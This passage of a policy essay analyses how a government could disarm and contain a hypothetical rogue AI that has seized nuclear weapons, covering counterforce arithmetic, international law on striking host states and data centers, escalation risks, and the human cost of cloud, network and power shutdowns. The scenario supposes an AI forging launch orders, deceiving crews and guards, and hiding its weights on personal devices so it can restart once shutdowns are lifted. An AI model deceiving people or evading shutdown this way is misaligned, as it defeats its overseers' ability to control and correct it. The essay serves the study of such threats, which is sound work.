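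Missile defense could intercept some of the missiles that survive the strike. Pimpale credits the United States with 44 interceptors, each 55% accurate. If four are fired at each surviving missile and fail independently, all four miss about 4% of the time. Each of the AI's 10 weapons then has roughly a 0.4% chance of getting past both the strike and the interceptors, and the chance that none does is about 96%, up from 35% without missile defense. This improvement depends on the AI's reserve being small; Pimpale calls the same system "grossly inadequate" against a superpower. The figure also assumes that each weapon is a single warhead on a long-range missile, and not, for example, a bomb in a shipping container, which interceptors could not stop.

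### Weapons in silos

A government knows where its own silos are, so f is close to 1 and the remaining problem is k. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, two American political scientists, argued in 2017 that this problem is largely solved. Their Belfer Center brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, says that states protect their arsenals by hardening them, hiding them and building many weapons, and that better accuracy and sensing are undermining the first two methods. In 1985, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo. In 2017, Lieber and Press put that chance at about 90%.

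In *Article Review 88*, a mostly favorable review of their work, Ludvik (2017) explains that accurate warheads are more likely to hit a silo and can also be fired at it in quick succession. A warhead that misses can still destroy or deflect the next one when it explodes, which used to rule out a quick second shot. If none miss, planners can send several at each silo in case some break down in flight. Two independent shots, each with a 90% chance of success, give the 99% that the illustration calls for. Accurate warheads can also be smaller and explode high enough to avoid fallout, and Ludvik adds that precise conventional weapons can now destroy even a silo. A government could therefore, in principle, destroy a captured missile on its own soil without a nuclear explosion.

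The government may be able to disable the AI's weapons without destroying anything. Soldiers guard the silos and technicians maintain the missiles, and if the AI has taken over only the launch orders, these people are still on the government's side. 38 North, a publication on North Korea, similarly distinguishes a sudden crisis at the center of that country's regime, in which the weapons might stay physically secure, from a gradual loss of control from the edges. Technicians can also disable a missile by hand, which might be more effective than bombing it if the AI controls only the electronics. In 1991 the United States took its Minuteman II missiles off alert by having crews open a safety switch in each silo, which kept the engine from igniting.

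Troops and governments have kept nuclear weapons from being seized during upheavals. In *Beyond Crises*, a chapter of *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises*, Bunn retells a Soviet episode in which troops dug a trench in a runway with cannon fire to scare off a crowd, so that they could fly nuclear weapons out before armed gangs arrived. During the 1961 generals' revolt in French Algeria, a nuclear test device was in the Sahara, possibly within the rebels' reach. France exploded it a few days after the revolt began, which kept it out of their hands. The Jordan Times' *Nuclear weapons in civil war zones* lists this among several upheavals in which governments kept control of their arsenals, but warns against assuming that weapons will always stay safe.

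This gets much harder if the AI has won over the guards or the base commander. The government would then have to storm the site, and the AI could launch when the shooting started. Cutting the launch links first would help, but they were designed to work during a nuclear war. According to Long, American launch orders travel by landline or on various radio frequencies, depending on the weapon. Changing the cryptographic keys might work better than jamming, because crews would then reject the AI's forged orders, but they would need to get the new keys from someone they trusted.

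### Launchers on the road

Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks, which usually stay in their garrisons in peacetime and disperse when tensions rise. For these weapons, f is the problem. Lieber and Press say mobile missiles are easier to find now than in the 1991 Gulf War, when the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's. Analysts now have radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and computers to sort through the data. Lieber and Press modeled how much of North Korea's road network such sensors could watch, with impressive results. But Ludvik notes that they concede in a footnote that the results don't carry over directly to countries as big as Russia and China.

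The longer the gap between satellite passes, the farther a mobile launcher can move. According to *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024), the company Planet had 21 high-resolution satellites that could photograph a place about six times a day, and planned to raise this to as many as 30 times a day. With six evenly spaced passes, a launcher driving at 50 kilometers per hour could be up to 200 kilometers away by the next photograph, which leaves a circle of 126,000 square kilometers to search. With 30 passes, the circle shrinks to about 5,000 square kilometers. Covering even that would take about 180 of the 100-kiloton warheads described earlier, if each wrecked everything within three kilometers. Launchers mostly keep to roads, so the real search area would be smaller.

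Continuous tracking would avoid this problem. In *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 doctoral thesis at MIT, MacDonald simulated radar satellites following mobile launchers and found that it would take at least 50 satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars. Cheap countermeasures could still defeat the system, and Lalwani mentions simple ones such as netting over roads and decoy vehicles. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) also doubted that a proposed American radar system could keep track of China's launchers, though he didn't think their survival was guaranteed against an arsenal as large as America's. MacDonald's cost estimate may become too high as satellites and launches get much cheaper, but countermeasures are also getting cheaper.

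Nearly all of this research assumes that the searchers are viewing an enemy's territory from above. A government searching for its own missing launchers could close roads, question the crews' families and ask the public for sightings. A mobile launcher needs fuel and, for now, people to drive it, so the AI would have to keep those people obedient for as long as it wanted to keep the missile.

### Submarines

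A missile submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, by Winter-Levy's figure, so a strike that missed one submarine could leave an enemy with enough warheads to destroy a country. Lieber and Press point out that during parts of the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Ludvik objects that this is evidence only of how vulnerable submarines used to be, because current figures are secret.

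Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, reviewed the technologies that might expose submarines and concluded that only one, the use of AI to process sound from passive sonar, could improve detection. Sanchez expects the gains to be gradual and considers a real threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, adds that navies can use the same sensors and underwater drones to protect their submarines.

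Pimpale is more optimistic about finding submarines. He imagines radar satellites that spot the wake a submarine leaves on the surface, lasers that reach 200 meters deep in clear weather, and underwater drones that follow whatever the satellites find. A paper published by OpenAI describes a world in which AI makes undersea sensing research advance ten times faster by 2030. Navies would then face capabilities in 2040 that they had expected much later. Forecasts that span decades depend on assumptions about the pace of research, and that pace is changing. But a government in the hypothetical case would have to find the submarine within days, using the sensors it already had.

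A government might do better to talk to a missile submarine's crew than to attack the submarine. A typical crew has more than a hundred people, and an AI could hardly seize the submarine without them. It would more likely deceive them with forged orders. The government's best response would then be to send a genuine message, if the crew was still listening and could tell it from the forgeries.

### Whether AI makes disarming strikes easier

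The newest question in the counterforce debate is whether a country with much better AI could disarm its rivals. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that it might be able to by the mid-2030s. An attacker would have to prevent a launch on warning, destroy the submarines, launchers and silos, intercept whatever survived, and overcome its own reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks all of this has been physically possible but too expensive. Much of the cost of satellites and missiles is engineering and paperwork, which AI could do, and he expects this to make military hardware up to ten times cheaper.

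Lalwani and Winter-Levy doubt that any attacker could be sure enough that it had found every weapon. In their interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Lalwani said that a state could be certain of this only if it were also certain that it had seen through every countermeasure. It couldn't test the attack beforehand. Winter-Levy added that even very rapid AI progress wouldn't change the laws of physics, and that armed forces adopt new technology slowly.

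Pimpale describes what an attacker could build, while Lalwani questions whether a president would trust it, so they disagree less than it seems. Her doubt matters more when the enemy is an AI, because analysts would probably use AI to search the satellite images, and the rogue AI might have altered the images or the software. Pimpale's argument also depends on the attacker having the better AI. If the rogue AI were better at designing decoys than the government was at spotting them, it would have the cost advantage he describes.

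Past cases are a poor guide. Ludvik observes that great powers have several times considered disarming a small nuclear power but have never done it. He attributes this to conventional deterrence, alliances, norms and geography, few of which would protect a rogue AI. Also, none of those small powers had already used a nuclear weapon.

### Hidden weapons

The public literature on collapsing states covers the hardest case, in which outsiders don't know how many weapons exist. An older Brookings analysis estimated that North Korea had 8 to 10 weapons at unknown locations. 38 North's *The WMD Challenges Posed by a Collapse of North Korea* (2015) warned that nobody knew how many plants, depots and storage sites foreign troops would have to secure, and that a slow search could let someone use the weapons or pass them on. Peters (2017), in *A New Approach to Eliminating North Korean Weapons of Mass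 Destruction*, says troops must find the sites, seize them and dismantle the warheads, while ships and aircraft stop anyone from moving weapons out.

Experts were not hopeful about outside efforts to secure loose nuclear weapons. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings, writing when Pakistan had roughly 100 weapons, thought that American action without Pakistani cooperation would probably be "too little, too late", and that in most scenarios the United States could usefully do only what the Pakistanis asked. Brian Jenkins of RAND said at the Stimson Center that outside intervention to secure loose weapons was "a long shot, at best", and much more complicated than the hunt for Osama bin Laden. A rogue AI's secret store would be harder to secure in one respect, because there would be no loyal officers inside to ask for help. If the store were abroad, the government would also have to get the host country's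 cooperation or act without it.

An unknown number of weapons affects the arithmetic in two ways. If the AI might have anywhere from 8 to 12 weapons, all equally likely, but the government will find every one before it strikes, the chance of destroying them all at 90% each is still about 35%. Uncertainty about the total does little harm by itself. But if there is a 20% chance that at least one weapon is missing from the government's list, the overall chance of success is

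0.8 × p^10,

where p is the chance against each of the 10 known weapons. With p at 99%, this is 72%, and even perfect strikes on all 10 can't raise it above 80%. The government also couldn't confirm afterward that it had succeeded. A quiet week might mean that the AI had nothing left, or that it was saving its last weapon.

Informants might help to complete the list. Somebody has to guard and maintain a hidden bomb, and many designs need fresh tritium, a radioactive gas that decays by about half every twelve years. Unless the AI had machines to do all of this, at least a few people would know where a weapon was, and one of them might know how many there were.

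## Striking the states and people behind the AI

A government that can't punish a rogue AI, which has no homeland, may be tempted to punish the states that host its machines and the people who built it or help it. Those states have territory that can be struck, and those people have homes, money and freedom to lose. American officials and scholars worked through a similar problem in the 2000s, when they feared that terrorists would get a nuclear weapon. Levi (2008), in *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism*, points out that it is unclear who sent a bomb that arrives in a shipping container, and that terrorist groups, unlike states, offer no clear target for retaliation.

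### Holding suppliers responsible for nuclear terrorism

Terrorists could hardly make highly enriched uranium or plutonium themselves, so their bomb would almost certainly contain material from some state's stockpile. Gallucci (2006), in *Averting Nuclear Catastrophe*, proposed "expanded deterrence", a threat to retaliate against states that gave terrorists weapons or material and against states that accidentally let them leak. Anders Corr's "negligence doctrine", in *Deterrence of Nuclear Terror* (2005), borrows from accident law. The terrorists are the direct cause of the explosion, but they are out of reach. A state that failed to secure its uranium is an indirect cause, and a threat might make it more careful. Corr cites the American rule on negligent entrustment, under which a gun owner is liable for handing the gun to someone he has reason to know will misuse it.

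American policy moved in the same direction. In October 2006, as Levi recounts, President George W. Bush warned North Korea that it would be "accountable" for passing terrorists a bomb or the material for one. In February 2008 his national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, extended the warning to any state or non-state actor "supporting or enabling" terrorist efforts to get or use weapons of mass destruction. Levi noticed that "enabling" could cover a state that had lost a weapon through carelessness, and that Hadley also mentioned "overwhelming force", which hinted at a nuclear response.

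Levi thought such threats were a mistake against every country except North Korea. Russia and Pakistan already had more reason to fear a terrorist bomb in Moscow or Islamabad than American retaliation, and nobody would believe a threat to attack Russia. A country that expected punishment would also have a reason to hide a theft and to keep out foreign experts who could help secure its uranium, because they would learn what the uranium looks like and could use that to trace it after an attack. After one explosion, the United States would need that country's help to find the next bomb. Levi wanted Washington to promise that no state would suffer for reporting a theft, and to use milder pressure in peacetime, such as conditions on sales of sensitive technology.

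He made an exception for North Korea because its leaders might sell a bomb on purpose. Even there, he recommended non-nuclear strikes on military and industrial targets that stopped short of overthrowing the regime, because leaders about to lose power would not help recover a second bomb.

Lieber and Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, doubted that any state would give terrorists a nuclear weapon, because it would expect to be caught. Investigators had identified the group responsible for 97% of the attacks that killed ten or more people on the territory of the United States or a major ally. The Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, a short version of the same argument, gives a figure of 73% for high-casualty attacks in general. Lieber and Press argued that tracing the group to its sponsor would then be easy, because most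 groups have only one or two sponsors and Pakistan was the only sponsor of terrorism with nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied that terrorists were more likely to steal the material, and a state can't be deterred from a theft it never intended.

### Hosts, developers and helpers

Lieber and Press's argument depends on a sponsor who chooses to hand over a weapon. In the invented case no state made that choice, so a host is more like a country from which terrorists have stolen uranium. It may not know that the AI is there. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* notes that information about which services run in a given data center is seldom readily available. An AI that rented machines under a false name would be hidden from the operator as well. *Clouds of war* (2026), from UNIDIR, the United Nations'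 disarmament research institute, points out that computing work also crosses borders freely. A country might therefore host the AI for a single afternoon. The host could also be a victim, if the AI had broken into its machines or was threatening its cities.

The list of suspects would also be much longer, because few countries have enough material for a bomb but many have a building that could hold two servers. Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so if the AI had destroyed an American city, the country most likely to have hosted it through carelessness would be the United States itself.

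A company that ignored warnings about its own model fits Corr's idea of negligence better than a host does. Courts could punish it afterward, and that prospect might make other developers more careful. Attacking the company during the crisis would be foolish, because its engineers know the model best, and the AI no longer needs them once it has copies of its weights elsewhere.

Ordinary deterrence should work best on people who knowingly help the AI, such as a guard beside a hidden warhead, because they can fear prison or death and can change sides. But the AI can threaten them too, and it may have lied to other helpers about their work. A guard who thinks he is protecting medical equipment won't realize that a warning to the AI's accomplices is meant for him.

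### Whether to threaten hosts

The best argument for threatening hosts is that they would then guard their own systems. A Hoover Institution essay criticizes the United States for letting "willful inaction" against catastrophic threats go unpunished. A country that expected to lose its data centers if a rogue AI ran on them might check who was renting them and practice switching them off. Without that threat, it might not bother if the AI endangered only others. Levi acknowledges that some states, such as Georgia and Kazakhstan, had poorly secured material but no terrorists of their own to worry about, though he adds that such states generally cooperated well with the United States already.

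Levi's warning about hidden thefts applies to hosts too. Suppose that a host finds the AI on its machines. Reporting this brings the host a benefit B, mainly outside help in stopping the AI, but it also tells the attacked government whom to punish. Let L be the host's loss from the punishment, and t the chance that investigators would trace the AI to it anyway. If the government punishes every host it identifies, reporting costs L and silence costs t × L on average, so the host reports only if

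B > (1 − t) × L.

Suppose B is 2 and t is 50%. A host facing a mild punishment of 2 will report, because the right-hand side is 1. Raising the punishment to 10 makes the right-hand side 5, so the harsher threat keeps the host quiet. If t were 97%, the rate in Lieber and Press's data, the right-hand side would be only 0.3 and the host would report despite the punishment of 10. Levi thinks North Korea's position is roughly like this high-t case, because the United States could probably trace its material. But an AI that moved between countries and erased its records could keep t low.

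A promise not to punish hosts that report removes the incentive to hide. Levi considered combining such a promise with punishment for states that knew of a theft and said nothing, but rejected the idea, partly because outsiders could hardly tell what Pakistani officials, for example, had known. It might be easier to establish what a host knew in the case of data centers. If the attacked government sends the host a list of machines and asks it to switch them off within the hour, both sides know when the host found out. A threat against hosts that refuse is therefore easier to defend than one against hosts that were careless.

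The host would still have to believe the list, and the AI could send forged requests until nobody trusted the real ones. Carrying out the threat would also kill people who could not have prevented the attack, and antagonize the government whose engineers are best placed to turn the machines off. *Mutually Assured Support*, another proposal for dealing with nuclear terrorism, would instead require member countries to prepare in advance and mobilize fully to help any member that terrorists attacked. A similar agreement on rogue AI could commit its members to disconnect machines at one another's request.

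### Force on another state's territory

The United Nations Charter bans the use of force between states but preserves the right of self-defense against an "armed attack". A nuclear explosion in a city would clearly be one. *Self-Defence and Non-State Actors* (Tsagourias, 2025) explains that lawyers disagree about whether the attacker has to be a state.

On the traditional view, a victim may use force only against a state that was behind the attack. The International Court of Justice set a high bar for this in 1986, when it ruled in *Nicaragua v. United States* that supplying fighters with weapons and logistical support was not itself an armed attack. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) applies the related rules on state responsibility to AI. A state is responsible for any system its own armed forces field, but for a private group's system only if the state had "effective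 control" over the operation. A commercial data center unknowingly renting chips to an AI falls far short of that test. An AI that had escaped from an army's own laboratory would be a harder case.

A state that carelessly hosts a rogue AI might still be breaking the law. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states must address threats to life that arise on their territory and endanger people abroad, including a misaligned AI that humans no longer control. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) similarly predicts that AI will be among the non-state actors that states must protect people from. But Tsagourias stresses that a state's responsibility for an attack does not by itself give the victim a right to use force.

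The main alternative is the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, under which a victim may strike a non-state attacker in another country if that country can't or won't stop the attacks. Many states have relied on it, openly or implicitly, including for strikes on the Islamic State in Syria. Mexico rejects it as having no basis in the UN Charter. Tsagourias considers its status unsettled and notes that nobody has defined "unable" or "unwilling" or said how much evidence a victim needs. A survey in Lawfare found that some states have invoked the doctrine themselves and criticized others for using it.

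Tsagourias's own view is more favorable to an attacked government. He argues that a state may defend itself against an armed attack, whoever carried it out, and that self-defense excuses incidental violations of the host's sovereignty. He has groups such as Hamas in mind, but his reasoning seems to cover an AI too. He leaves aside the further condition that force must be necessary. Bombing the machines would be hard to call necessary if the host were willing and able to switch them off in time.

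Israel's strike on Hamas officials in Doha on September 9, 2025 shows how far a government can stretch the doctrine. Qatar was mediating between Israel and Hamas at the time. In *The Unwilling or Unable Doctrine and the Doha Strike*, Dadkhah Aseman and Bagherzadeh (2026) argue that Qatar was hardly unable to act, and that treating mediation as unwillingness would make it harder to distinguish diplomacy from support for an attacker. A state hosting the AI could end up in Qatar's position if it kept a cluster running to negotiate with the AI, or because it feared that cutting the power would trigger a launch. They want any use of the doctrine to require clear evidence and meaningful engagement with the host state. They also point to proposals that would tie defensive action to cooperation with the host state when it is unable but not unwilling to act.

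### When a data center is a lawful target

Even a government that may lawfully use force abroad is limited in what it can target. The law of armed conflict deals with fighting between states or organized armed groups, so it is uncertain whether it would cover a fight with an AI alone. Striking a host state without its consent could well make that law apply, because hostilities between two states are enough to start an armed conflict. Just Security's analysis of the Amazon strikes reaches that conclusion about Iran's bombardment of the UAE and Bahrain.

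Under this law, a data center is civilian unless it is a "military objective", meaning that it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and that destroying it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. A data center sending launch orders to the AI's missiles would presumably qualify. Just Security's July 2026 primer, *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, explains that attackers must judge each object separately. A government could not declare every AI data center in a country a target just because the AI was running in one of them. The building also becomes civilian again once the military use ends and there is no good reason to expect it to resume, which makes targeting difficult if the AI can move out in a few minutes.

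These rules favor disabling strikes over punishment because, according to the primer, pressure on an enemy to give in is not a military advantage. A government might therefore lawfully bomb a cluster to stop a launch, but it could not bomb a civilian cluster to match a lost city, as in Goldstein's list. It might try to justify the second kind of strike as a reprisal, an otherwise unlawful act intended to make an enemy obey the law. A 1977 treaty forbids its parties to carry out reprisals against civilian objects, but the United States has not joined it and disputes that the ban binds everyone. Even outside the treaty, a government may aim a reprisal only at the state responsible for the original violation, which rules out an innocent host.

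Most data centers would serve banks and hospitals as well as the AI. The United States and Israel treat such a building as a single target, so they don't count damage to the civilian servers inside as collateral harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, says that attackers must count it. Both sides agree that attackers must count harm to people inside and nearby. Under the rule of proportionality, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. That harm includes foreseeable deaths from a hospital losing its computers, but not the inconvenience of being unable to reach a bank account.

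Copies affect this balance. According to Just Security's analysis, destroying one of several data centers may bring little advantage if the others store the same data. In the earlier example with 50 sites, destroying one ordinary copy would therefore justify very little harm to civilians, while destroying the only site with a link to the missiles might justify much more.

Attackers must also take all feasible precautions, such as using a cyber operation against particular servers instead of a bomb. If the host will cooperate, cutting power to the servers is an obvious precaution. A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) would be very hard to reconcile with these rules because it affects everything within range.

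Lawyers disagree even about this year's real strikes on data centers. The Opinio Juris post *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) calls Iran's attacks likely war crimes, while Just Security's analysis finds too little public information to judge definitively. SMEX, a digital rights group, holds that data centers should not be lawful targets at all. Hathaway, Khan and Revkin warn that attacks on "dual-use" objects, a category the law doesn't recognize, have already put civilians at great risk. It is also unclear whether data center staff may be targeted. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, but UNIDIR leaves open whether running a data center with both military and civilian users counts.

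### How other nuclear powers might react

In the invented case, the attacked government knows that an AI was responsible. Other nuclear powers would have only its word for that while they watched it prepare to launch missiles after losing a city. In *Non-State Terrorism and Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Hayes describes the same danger after a terrorist bomb. Each nuclear state chooses its moves partly by guessing how the others will interpret them, and several wrong guesses in quick succession could lead to war.

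A country can easily mistake an incoming missile's payload or target. Radar can't show whether a missile carries a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and an American land-based missile fired at China would probably pass over Russia. Delaney notes that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that an attack on it may seem more escalatory than the attacker intends. This is another reason to build data centers in remote places.

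A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) would be far worse. Vermeer writes that using one abroad without communication among governments and a credible signal of intent "would look exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike", and that even partner nations might respond in kind. It could also damage the communications that a government would need to find out what was happening.

Prior notice could help. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised each other at least 24 hours' warning of planned launches of long-range ballistic missiles. Notice of a strike on an AI might give the number of missiles, the launch site and the target. If radar then showed four missiles heading where the notice said, the other side would have some reason to wait, though a government planning a real first strike could send the same message. A full day's warning would also give the AI,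 if it read the message, time to copy the hypothetical model more than a hundred times over a single 10-gigabit connection. Notice would probably have to come much closer to launch, through channels that the AI couldn't read or imitate.

The host's consent would help more, because a strike it had agreed to would not violate its sovereignty, and nobody would have to argue about whether it was unwilling or unable to act. The host could also evacuate the building and tell its radar crews what to expect. But a host that consents can usually send engineers instead, so consent to a missile matters mainly when armed helpers hold the site or there is no time to reach it. In much of the world, one country's consent would also not be enough for a HEMP, because a burst that exposes a million square kilometers reaches about 560 kilometers in every direction and would affect several of the host's neighbors.

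All of this would be easier to arrange before a crisis. At the end of 1999, when people feared the date change would make computers fail, Russian and American officers sat together in Colorado and watched the same missile-warning data, so that neither country would mistake a computer fault for an attack. A similar arrangement for rogue AI would let officers confirm a warning face to face, without relying on a message the AI might have forged.

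## What the strikes would do to the side that makes them

A strike on a rogue AI could badly hurt the country that ordered it, even if neither the AI nor another state fired back. The AI would own hardly anything, so it would run on servers that may also handle hospital records and card payments, and draw electricity from the grid that powers drinking-water pumps and food refrigeration. A government might hold back for fear of losing these services, which would be a form of self-deterrence.

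The armed forces use the same systems. William Graham, who chaired a congressional commission on electromagnetic pulse attacks, said at a 2008 hearing that American air bases and seaports need electricity, fuel, food and water, and mostly get them from civilian suppliers (House Armed Services Committee, *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack*, 2009). The missiles are tougher. Graham said that Cold War engineers designed them, their bases and the strategic communications to keep working through a pulse of about 50,000 volts per meter. A HEMP might therefore do more to stop the troops sent to recapture a seized missile than to stop the missile.

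### What an AI needs and what people would lose

The most developed account of these costs comes from Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. He lists five things that an advanced AI depends on, roughly in order of how much people would suffer from losing them:

1. Data centers
2. Networks
3. Autonomous robots
4. Production, meaning the factories that make things the AI needs
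5. Power generation and distribution

Gruetzemacher argues that an AI needs all five to operate worldwide, though some might be enough for it to survive in one region. In the invented case, robots and production would matter little in the first few days. They would matter later, because an AI without robots needs people to replace chips as they wear out.

He first separates cases in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be impossible. In the impossible cases, only earlier preparation could have helped. He then divides the costly cases into accidents and hostile AIs. An accident might be many AI agents reacting to one another faster than anyone can supervise them. Automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash, suit accidents because operators can reset them quickly. A hostile AI works against the response, so officials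 have to authorize each step deliberately and keep it in place until they have confirmed the danger is over.

Gruetzemacher sorts the measures into three classes. These are the ones he proposes against a hostile AI:

| Class | Measures | Cost to people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, sending other AI software after it, disrupting at most one data center | Mostly local |
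| 1 | Shutting down groups of data centers or cloud regions, cutting networks, disabling robots | Severe economic damage, and possibly a collapse of supply chains if it lasts for days |
| 2 | Shutting down power and production over a wide area | Near-certain catastrophe, with billions of people at risk of losing medical care, food and water |

Gruetzemacher suggests using each class only when the AI is doing about as much damage as the measures would. A destroyed city would surely justify Class 1 on that test, though the better comparison is with the harm the AI would still do if nobody stopped it. Class 2 would be justified only if that harm were enormous. He reserves it for the imminent loss of human control over the future, and mentions a HEMP or other nuclear weapons as possible ways to carry out Class 2 measures.

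There may be no moderate option between the first two classes. Gruetzemacher thinks that an AI that has spread beyond one data center is unlikely to be in only two or three, so the response would probably have to jump from one building to a large part of a country's computing. Acting in what he calls the self-exfiltration window, the short period when a capable AI has escaped but hasn't yet set up backups, would do the attacker much less harm. An AI that had acquired nuclear weapons would presumably be well past that window.

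### Lifting the measures too early

Gruetzemacher also warns that if governments restore power and networks while a copy survives, they are roughly back where they started.

In his example, the AI splits its weights among many people's personal devices before the shutdown and leaves behind a small program that follows the news. When the program reads that governments are relaxing their measures, it reassembles the weights and restarts the AI. The AI would run slowly, but it would know how its first attempt had failed.

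Governments could look for surviving copies with software like Vermeer's hunter/killer AI. Gruetzemacher would use it only at this stage, because it can't cut off an AI's power or networks immediately. Operators could also restart their computers in a restricted "safe mode". The surest method is to leave some measures in place indefinitely, for instance by restoring electricity but keeping networks off until people have replaced the computers and network equipment. Gruetzemacher doubts that any government would go that far unless the damage had already come close to threatening human survival.

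The risk of a relapse adds to the price of every measure. Suppose that a shutdown costs C, and that each time there is a chance s that a copy survives, the threat returns and the government has to start again. The average number of shutdowns is then 1 / (1 − s), so the expected cost of finally getting rid of the AI is

C / (1 − s).

If s is 50%, the damage to the country doubles on average. In the earlier illustration, one strike on each of 50 sites left a 92% chance that some copy survived, so the government would need about 13 rounds on average. Even this is optimistic, because the AI would learn from each round and the country would have less left to lose in the next.

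### Losing cloud services and networks

Two recent accidents give some idea of what Class 1 would cost. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines canceled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Parametrix, an insurer of cloud outages, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost about $5.4 billion. In October 2025, a fault in a single AWS region disrupted banks, airlines and messaging apps for most of a day, and the risk modeler CyberCube estimated the insured losses at between $38 million and $581 million. In 2018, Lloyd's of London and the modeling company AIR estimated that losing a leading cloud provider for three to six days would cost American businesses about $15 billion.

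These are modest sums for a country that has just lost a city, but they come from faults that engineers fixed in hours or days because nothing had burned. Amazon still could not restart some of its Gulf sites six months after Iran's drones hit them. The effect on the public would also depend on which buildings the government struck. The giant sites that train AI models probably hold few hospital records, so losing one might cause less trouble than losing an ordinary cloud region where the AI was renting a few machines.

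Estimates for national internet shutdowns are even lower, perhaps because they leave so much out. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development put the direct cost of Egypt's five-day shutdown in 2011 at about $90 million, mostly in lost telecommunications revenue. Deloitte estimated in 2016 that a highly connected country would lose $23.6 million a day for every 10 million people. At that rate, the United States, with about 340 million people, would lose roughly $800 million a day.

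The daily loss today would surely be much higher than Deloitte's estimate. When one Canadian company, Rogers, lost its network for most of a day in July 2022, more than 12 million customers lost service, debit-card payments stopped working across the country, and some people couldn't reach emergency services. People can put off a purchase for a day, but after a week without payments, shops would have trouble restocking. A daily estimate doesn't account for how this damage would build up.

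### Deaths in two blackouts

The evidence on blackouts is better, and much grimmer. In February 2021, a winter storm forced the Texas grid operator to order the largest deliberate blackout in American history to keep the grid from collapsing. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, according to FERC (2021), the federal energy regulator. Burst pipes and power cuts also left 14 million people under notices to boil their water.

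The state's final count was 246 deaths, close to two thirds of them from hypothermia and 8% from carbon monoxide (Svitek, 2022). BuzzFeed News compared all deaths that week with the number that would normally have occurred and estimated 702 extra deaths, with a range of 426 to 978 (KUT, 2021). A statistician who had advised BuzzFeed later raised the estimate to 814 but called it "very, very preliminary" (KUT, 2022). Neighboring states had the same cold without the widespread blackouts and saw no jump in deaths, which suggests that the loss of power caused many of the deaths in Texas. S&P Global (2021) puts the cost to the Texas economy at $80 billion to $130 billion.

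Losing two services at once may be much worse than losing either one. Downer, Holland and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents*, followed 45,439 long-stay residents of Texas nursing homes. In homes that lost both power and water, the weekly death rate was about 0.6 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been, compared with a normal rate of around 0.5%. They found no significant increase in homes that lost only one. The estimate for homes that lost both is very imprecise, but it is a reason to worry about any plan that cuts several systems together.

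Texas also shows how a deliberate blackout can spread. Gas wells and pipelines need electricity, and many power stations need gas. FERC attributed about a fifth of the fall in gas production to power cuts at gas facilities, and the ordered blackouts may have caused some of those cuts. A government that blacked out a region to stop an AI could lose power stations it had meant to keep.

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025 was a much milder case. It lasted about ten hours, in good weather, and officials reported eight deaths. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimated 167 extra deaths in Spain from the day of the blackout through two days after, with a range of 28 to 300. Most of these deaths were among women over 84. The paper detected no increase in Portugal, and none in Spain over the full week, perhaps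 because some very frail people had died only a few days early. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) had earlier estimated 147 extra deaths, with a range that included zero. Spain's main business federation put the economic loss at €1.6 billion.

Scaling these figures up is crude but gives a rough sense of size. Spain's 167 deaths come to nearly 4 per million people on the mainland, and the 702 in Texas to about 24 per million Texans. A blackout across the United States would kill around 1,200 people at Spain's rate and around 8,000 at Texas's. A government might accept either number to prevent the destruction of a second city. These estimates are a poor guide to a blackout that lasts for months, because the ones in Spain and Texas ended before stores of food, fuel and medicine could run out.

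### The claim that 90% would die

The best-known figure for a long blackout is that up to 90% of Americans would be dead within a year. It appears in the transcript of the 2008 hearing, where Congressman Roscoe Bartlett described an unpublished novel, *One Second After*, in which a weapon explodes high over Nebraska and 90% of the population dies within a year. He asked Graham whether this was realistic. Graham replied, "We think that is in the correct range." He said that the country had no experience of such a loss, and that a basically rural economy could probably support about 30 million people, a tenth of the population.

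Peter Pry, who had worked for the same commission, repeated the number without citing the novel. He told Congress that a pulse attack or a severe solar storm could kill "9 of 10 Americans through starvation, disease, and societal collapse" (Pry, 2014). The review *An assessment of threats to the American power grid* (2019) looked for the source of the claim and found no published model behind it.

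Other members of the commission were less exact. Lowell Wood put the deaths from a year without power in the tens of millions, "perhaps a great deal more", according to The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die*. The 90% figure comes from a question about the novel, and Graham supported it only with one rough comparison with the past. The same article denies that the commission took its warning from the novel, which may well be true of the commission's general concern but not of the 90%.

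The comparison could mislead in either direction. The United States had about 31 million people in 1860 and 50 million in 1880, so the answer depends heavily on the year chosen. Farmers then had horses, hand tools and the skill to use them, which most people now lack. But modern farmers have better seed, and other countries could send food.

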